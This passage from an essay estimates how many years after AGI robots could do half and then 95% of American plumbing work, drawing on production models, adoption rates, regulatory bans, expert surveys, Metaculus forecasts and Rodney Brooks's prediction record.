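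The example probably exaggerates the last delay. By the time strict places allowed robots, the industry would be mature and its robots cheap and proven, so adoption there should be quicker. Driverless taxi companies went through a milder version of this pattern when they waited months for Californian permits while expanding elsewhere.

### Would competition make bans collapse?

Binder thinks bans on robots would be hard to sustain. If one American state kept them out, companies would build their factories in the next one, which would collect the profits. If the United States refused the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from using robots, and any country that went ahead would be vastly richer within a few years.

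This argument is strong for factories, which can move, but plumbing has to be done where the pipes are. If California bans robot plumbers, Nevada gains very little of its plumbing business, and no rival country gains a military advantage because Californians pay more for repairs. The dockworkers' ban has lasted partly for a similar reason. The contract covers the main container ports along two coasts, so a shipping company can't avoid it by moving to the next port.

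However, some plumbing work can be done out of state. A factory in Nevada could use robots to prefabricate bathrooms for California, leaving little for a local plumber to do. Factory-built homes may also come under different rules. Californians used plastic pipe in manufactured housing for years while the state kept it out of ordinary houses.

Permissive places also produce evidence of how well the robots work, which may put more pressure on strict places than lost business does. When California finally accepted CPVC, a state lawyer pointed to 25 years of use in 49 other states. Robots should build a record faster than pipes did, because 10,000 robots doing four jobs a day would complete more than 14 million repairs in a year. Slow leaks would still take time to appear. A good record elsewhere also doesn't guarantee approval, since the Court of Appeal let California exclude PEX when 49 states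 already allowed it.

If a robot visit cost $50 in Reno and a human visit cost $200 in Sacramento, Californian homeowners would also have a reason to complain. But most of them need a plumber only occasionally, while plumbers' whole income would be at stake. A ban could therefore last for years after robots had proved able to do the work, especially if owners could already use them under an exemption and so had little reason to campaign for wider access.

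## A worked estimate for plumbers

The first requirement for hiring a robot plumber is that enough robots exist. A few numbers are enough to estimate how long that would take, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* reports 504,500 American jobs in the trade in 2024, with median pay of $30.27 an hour, and projects growth of only 4% by 2034. Some of these jobs involve fitting pipes in refineries and power stations, so the total overstates the number of household plumbing jobs.

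| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plumbing jobs | 500,000 | Sourced: official count, rounded |
| Hours per job per year | 2,000 | Assumed: 40 hours a week for 50 weeks |
| Useful hours per robot per year | 4,000 | Assumed: about 11 hours a day |
| World humanoid output at the start | 200,000 a year | Sourced: Denain and Rivière's projection for the end of 2027 |
| Share of output going to American plumbing | 1% | Assumed |
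| Doubling time of output | 6, 12 or 24 months | Assumed: output doubled about every 6 months from 2022 to 2025 |

The 4,000 hours leave time for charging, repairs and travel between jobs. Evidence from an older factory robot suggests that a machine can keep up that pace. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) mentions a Sawyer, an upper-body robot from Brooks's former company, that had run for 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory retired it in late 2025. The company delivered Sawyers until 2018, so this one averaged at most about 5,000 hours a year. But it never had to climb stairs or lie under a sink, and most other Sawyers may not have lasted as long.

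### How many robots, and how soon

American plumbers work about a billion hours a year. Doing half of that work would take 125,000 robots. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3.75 billion, a quarter of what plumbers earn in a year for the same hours, so money is unlikely to be the limit. But if one in every hundred humanoids goes to American plumbing, the world would have to make 12.5 million to supply those 125,000.

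If output starts at *r* robots a year and doubles every *d* years, adding it up over *t* years gives the total made so far:

*r* × *d* / ln 2 × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1)

Setting this equal to *N*, the number the world has to make, and solving for *t* gives the wait:

*t* = *d* × log₂(1 + *N* × ln 2 / (*r* × *d*))

| Doubling time | Years until plumbing has 125,000 robots, at a 1% share | World output per year by then | Years at a 0.1% share |
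|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 | 18 million | 4.9 |
| 12 months | 5.5 | 9 million | 8.8 |
| 24 months | 9.0 | 4.5 million | 15.5 |

With a six-month doubling time, output after three years would be 12.8 million robots a year, above the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. With a twelve-month doubling time, it would be 1.6 million, near the bottom of what they consider clearly achievable. The wait at a 1% share is therefore probably between 3.2 and 5.5 years, if demand for robots jumps at the start.

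The 1% share is probably too high. Plumbing accounts for about 0.3% of American jobs. If manual workers are a third of the workforce and Americans buy a quarter of the world's humanoids, plumbing's proportional share is a little over 0.2%. Cutting the share to 0.1% means the world has to make ten times as many robots, but that is only about 3.3 doublings. It adds less than two years if output doubles every six months and six and a half years if it doubles every two years.

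Other mistakes in the inputs have similarly modest effects. If a robot takes twice as long as a person on each job, plumbing needs 250,000 robots, which adds about one doubling time to the wait. If robots wear out after a year and output doubles every year, only half of the robots ever made are still working, which also adds about one doubling time.

Plumbing could at first get much less than its proportional share of robots. Denain and Rivière expect logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing to drive early demand, partly because those jobs don't need fully dexterous hands. A warehouse can also run a robot for 7,000 hours a year instead of 4,000, keep a technician on site and train hundreds of machines on the same shelves. During an industrial boom, robot manufacturers would be eager buyers too.

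The main reason to expect a larger share is that plumbing pays well. Plumbers earn more than most warehouse workers, and customers pay far more per hour than the plumber receives. A company whose robot could do both jobs might make more money from plumbing, even if the robot sat idle at night.

### Adding the other stages

Enough robots could exist for years before they did half of the work. The next table gives one set of inputs for each of the three main views of the lag. Kokotajlo's one-year lag starts at superintelligence and the other two start at AGI, so if those events are a year apart, the first column needs an extra year to be comparable.

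| Input | One-year view | Several-years view | Decades view | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design: years to a capable prototype | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | Assumed |
| Reliability: years of trials before the first unaided paid job | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | Assumed |
| Start-up: years from that job to 1% of plumbing hours | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Assumed |
| Adoption: years from 10% to 90% of hours | 2 | 5 | 15 | Assumed, using past cases |
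| Permission: years added to the half date | 0 | 1 | 2 | Assumed |
| Permission: years added to the 95% date | 1 | 3 | 10 | Assumed |
| Production: doubling time | 2 months | 12 months | 14 months | Derived from each view's own figures |

*AI 2027* describes production of a million robots a month after its first year of superintelligence. To reach that rate from 200,000 robots a year, output would have to double about every two months. Forethought estimates a doubling time of 12 months for robots that build robots, and Lee's forecast implies a range of doubling times with 14 months at the slow end.

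Lee hasn't given a date for a prototype plumber, but his answers in his debate with Cotra imply a lag of about 40 years for AI that needs no humans. Making affordable robots in bulk would take 10 to 20 of those years, which leaves 20 to 30 for the prototype. Plumbing is a much easier target, so the table uses ten years.

Adoption took 15 years on average in one study of 21 innovations. Five years is near the fast end of the range for hybrid maize. Adoption in two years would be faster than either, and assumes that superintelligent companies can make robot repairs very cheap and persuade nearly everyone to try them.

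The first paid job comes when design and trials are finished, since a company can choose a place where the law already allows it. Robots do half of plumbing hours at the later of two dates:

- the adoption date, which is the first job + start-up + 1.05 × the adoption time + the delay from permission;
- the production date, which is the end of design + the time needed to make 12.5 million robots.

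The 1.05 comes from the logistic curve. For 95% of hours, the multiplier is 1.72 and the world has to make 23.75 million robots. Taking the later date lets production overlap with trials and adoption. In the several-years column, reaching half of plumbing hours would take nearly 15 years if all the stages ran one after another, but it takes about nine with the overlap.

| Years after the start event | One-year view | Several-years view | Decades view |
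|---|---|---|---|
| First unaided paid job | 0.5 | 2 | 13 |
| Enough robots for half of plumbing hours | 1.6 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Half of plumbing hours | 3 | 9 | 34 |
| 95% of plumbing hours | 5 | 15 | 52 |

In all three columns, adoption finishes after production. Even with Kokotajlo's growth rates and very fast adoption, it takes about three years before robots do half of the work. This doesn't contradict his guess of a year, because he was estimating the time until factories were full of robots. In this estimate, factories have made enough robots for plumbing after about a year and a half.

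Two changes would make the extremes more believable. The one-year view could use four years for adoption, the fastest regional figure for hybrid maize. The decades view could allow five years for a prototype instead of ten, because general AI models are already learning to control robots. With those changes, the estimates range from:

- six months to 8 years for the first unaided paid job;
- 5 to 29 years for half of plumbing hours;
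- 9 to 47 years for 95% of them.

### Which inputs matter most

The table below shows how many years each change to the several-years column adds. Every row except the last changes only one input.

| Change | First paid job | Half of hours | 95% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype takes 5 years, not 1 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Trials take 3 years, not 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Adoption takes 15 years, not 5 | 0 | +10.5 | +17 |
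| Permission adds 3 and 10 years, not 1 and 3 | 0 | +2 | +7 |
| Output doubles every 24 months, not 12 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Plumbing gets 0.1% of robots, not 1% | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Slower doubling and a smaller share together | 0 | +7 | +4 |

Design matters most for the first job, and adoption matters most for the two later milestones. Slow production or a small share of the robots causes little delay alone, because factories have nearly three years to spare while customers decide. Together they use up that time and delay the half date by seven years.

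Production matters more if adoption is fast. If adoption took two years instead of five to go from 10% to 90%, customers would be ready for robots to do half of the work early in year six, but there wouldn't be enough robots until the middle of that year. Any further increase in demand would only raise the price of the robots.

The model treats the inputs as independent, but some would move together. A robot that often floods kitchens would need longer trials, face stricter rules and find fewer customers. A very good one would do better on all three. The true range is therefore probably wider than the range we get by changing one input at a time.

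### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Another approach is to ask experts for dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It gave the same chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116.

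An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. The survey's organisers called the gap surprising and discussed it as an effect of how they had framed the question. The 774 people who answered about all occupations had first considered four: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to overlook when thinking about "tasks" in general.

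The gap also appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey in which 352 researchers gave much later dates for full automation of labour than for machines that could do every task. On average, they gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years and a 10% chance within 20.

The 69 years between 2047 and 2116 don't measure the lag between cognitive and physical automation, because both questions cover physical work and so neither date marks the start of the lag. Respondents to the occupations question were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so 2116 is the estimate for when someone could build a robot for the last remaining job, whether or not anyone had bought it. Plumbing could be automatable long before that.

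The dates are also unstable. The forecast for all occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, and that 48-year change is larger than almost any estimate of the lag. The survey is good evidence that wording affects long-range forecasts, but it is little help in choosing inputs for the plumber estimate.

### The Metaculus questions

More recent forecasts ask about particular machines. Epoch AI has a series of ten robotics questions on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of people who forecast as a hobby or a profession. On 5 December 2026, these included:

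| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When could robots put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
| What is the most drone deliveries anyone will make in one year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |

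The house question comes closest to plumbing. A robot that can build a house alone can presumably install the pipes, though new pipework in an open frame is easier than a repair behind a finished wall. If AGI arrived at the start of 2030, the August 2032 date would imply a lag of about two and a half years, close to the two years in the several-years column. If AGI arrived in 2033, the robot would come first, making the lag to that milestone negative. Forecasters don't give an AGI date as part of this question, so we can't tell which lag they expect.

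The 80% figure for a $500 billion project matters for production because, at $30,000 each, $500 billion would buy nearly 17 million robots, more than the 12.5 million in the plumbing calculation. A project that large could also start before AGI, which would shorten the lag.

Forecasters thought simpler assembly would come sooner. In June, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had an estimate of August 2030. Late in 2025, Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) had an estimate of April 2032 for a reliable general household robot, with a range from 2029 to 2037. But forecasters on the site didn't expect a robot that could safely change a baby's nappy until July 2041. They evidently think it will take years for people to trust even a good household robot with the most delicate work, and the same might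 be true of a robot plumber working with gas.

These forecasts deserve only modest weight. Sixteen people is a very small group, and several of the questions cover what a robot can do, not how fast households would adopt it. The estimates can also change quickly. In September 2025, forecasters gave a 48% chance that before 2030 a company would sell a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 that could learn new tasks from video. By July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was 74%, with 112 people taking part.

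### Who has been right about AI

Forecasters' past errors could help decide which of these numbers to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months mostly happened within 6 to 18 months.

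Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he still underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Alpöge proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026.

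Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found, however, that the median forecasts for several 2025 tests were about right. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, was 20 percentage points too low. People may therefore be reasonably good at predicting a year ahead but much worse over longer periods, when a mistake about the rate of progress compounds.

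Nearly all of these measures concern cognitive work or the revenue it earns. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. So forecasters have made much smaller errors about AI's effects on the economy than about its abilities.

### Who has been right about robots

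Predictions about robots have more often been too optimistic than too pessimistic. In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) gave Tesla a 33% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. By September 2025 they had cut that to 8%. Their mistake was about Tesla rather than the whole industry, since by then forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) gave China a 95% chance of doing so by the end of 2025.

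Company leaders have made bolder claims. Brooks mentions one who said humanoids would be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If world output were 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and then doubled every six months, factories would make only about nine million by the end of 2030, for all countries and uses combined.

Brooks has kept the most careful public record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions, many in the form "no earlier than", and he has scored them every year since. The table gives his position on five of them in mid-2026, taken from his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

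| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 | Nobody has demonstrated one |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 | In danger of being too early |
| Robots that carry packages from a van to inside the front door | 2028 | Nobody has a plausible demonstration |
| Robots that give elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Nobody can reliably do even one kind |
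| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | 2028 | Will not happen before then |

People thought Brooks was very pessimistic in 2018, but he now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. He also has experience with household robots, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

Brooks's record shows that he hasn't been too pessimistic, but not that he can predict when a robot will arrive, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the date. If nobody ever builds a robot that helps elderly people out of bed, his 2028 date will still count as correct. Brooks also scores his own predictions, and he declared three of the five correct about 18 months before their dates.

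The prediction that Waymo would reach fifty cities by the end of 2027 may have been closer to right than Brooks thought. He expected it to go from five cities to ten in 2026 and didn't think it could grow fivefold the year after. It had reached 15 metropolitan areas by October 2026, so it would need to grow a little over threefold in 2027, about as much as it grew in the first ten months of 2026. That still seems unlikely, but no longer absurd. Robots also completed most of Holson's first household challenges sooner than he had expected.

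### Which record fits plumbing

The two records may differ because, as Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, people confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. Once a laboratory technique works, major improvements can arrive every six months, but by his account software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. He first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and Waymo still has only a few thousand cars.

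When a reader suggested that AI might now shorten these periods, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake in all his examples. That is a fair warning about hype, but it isn't an argument about AGI, because none of his examples involved a machine that could do the engineering, write the software and train the customers' staff. Some software has also spread in much less than 20 years, including AI, which more than a billion people now use.

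Todd's record fits the design stage best, because designing a robot and learning to control it are mostly cognitive work. Estimates of how soon AGI would produce a capable prototype should therefore lean early. Brooks's record fits reliability and adoption better, since those stages depend on robots surviving in real homes and on people choosing to pay for them. His dates assume ordinary engineers, so with AGI these stages should arrive somewhat sooner than his dates, especially where software caused the delay.

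This makes the several-years column's estimate of two years for the first paid job more believable than the decades column's 13. It is also a reason to allow more than the several-years column's five years for adoption when estimating when robots will do half of plumbing hours. Allowing ten years would move that date from year 9 to between years 14 and 15.

A forecaster who expects AGI too late and robots too early will underestimate the lag, because both errors shorten it. Suppose someone expects AGI in 2035 and robots doing half of plumbing hours in 2043, a lag of eight years. If AGI comes in 2031 and the robots in 2046, the lag is 15 years. Earlier AGI should bring the robots forward too, but the lag still grows unless they come forward by as many years.
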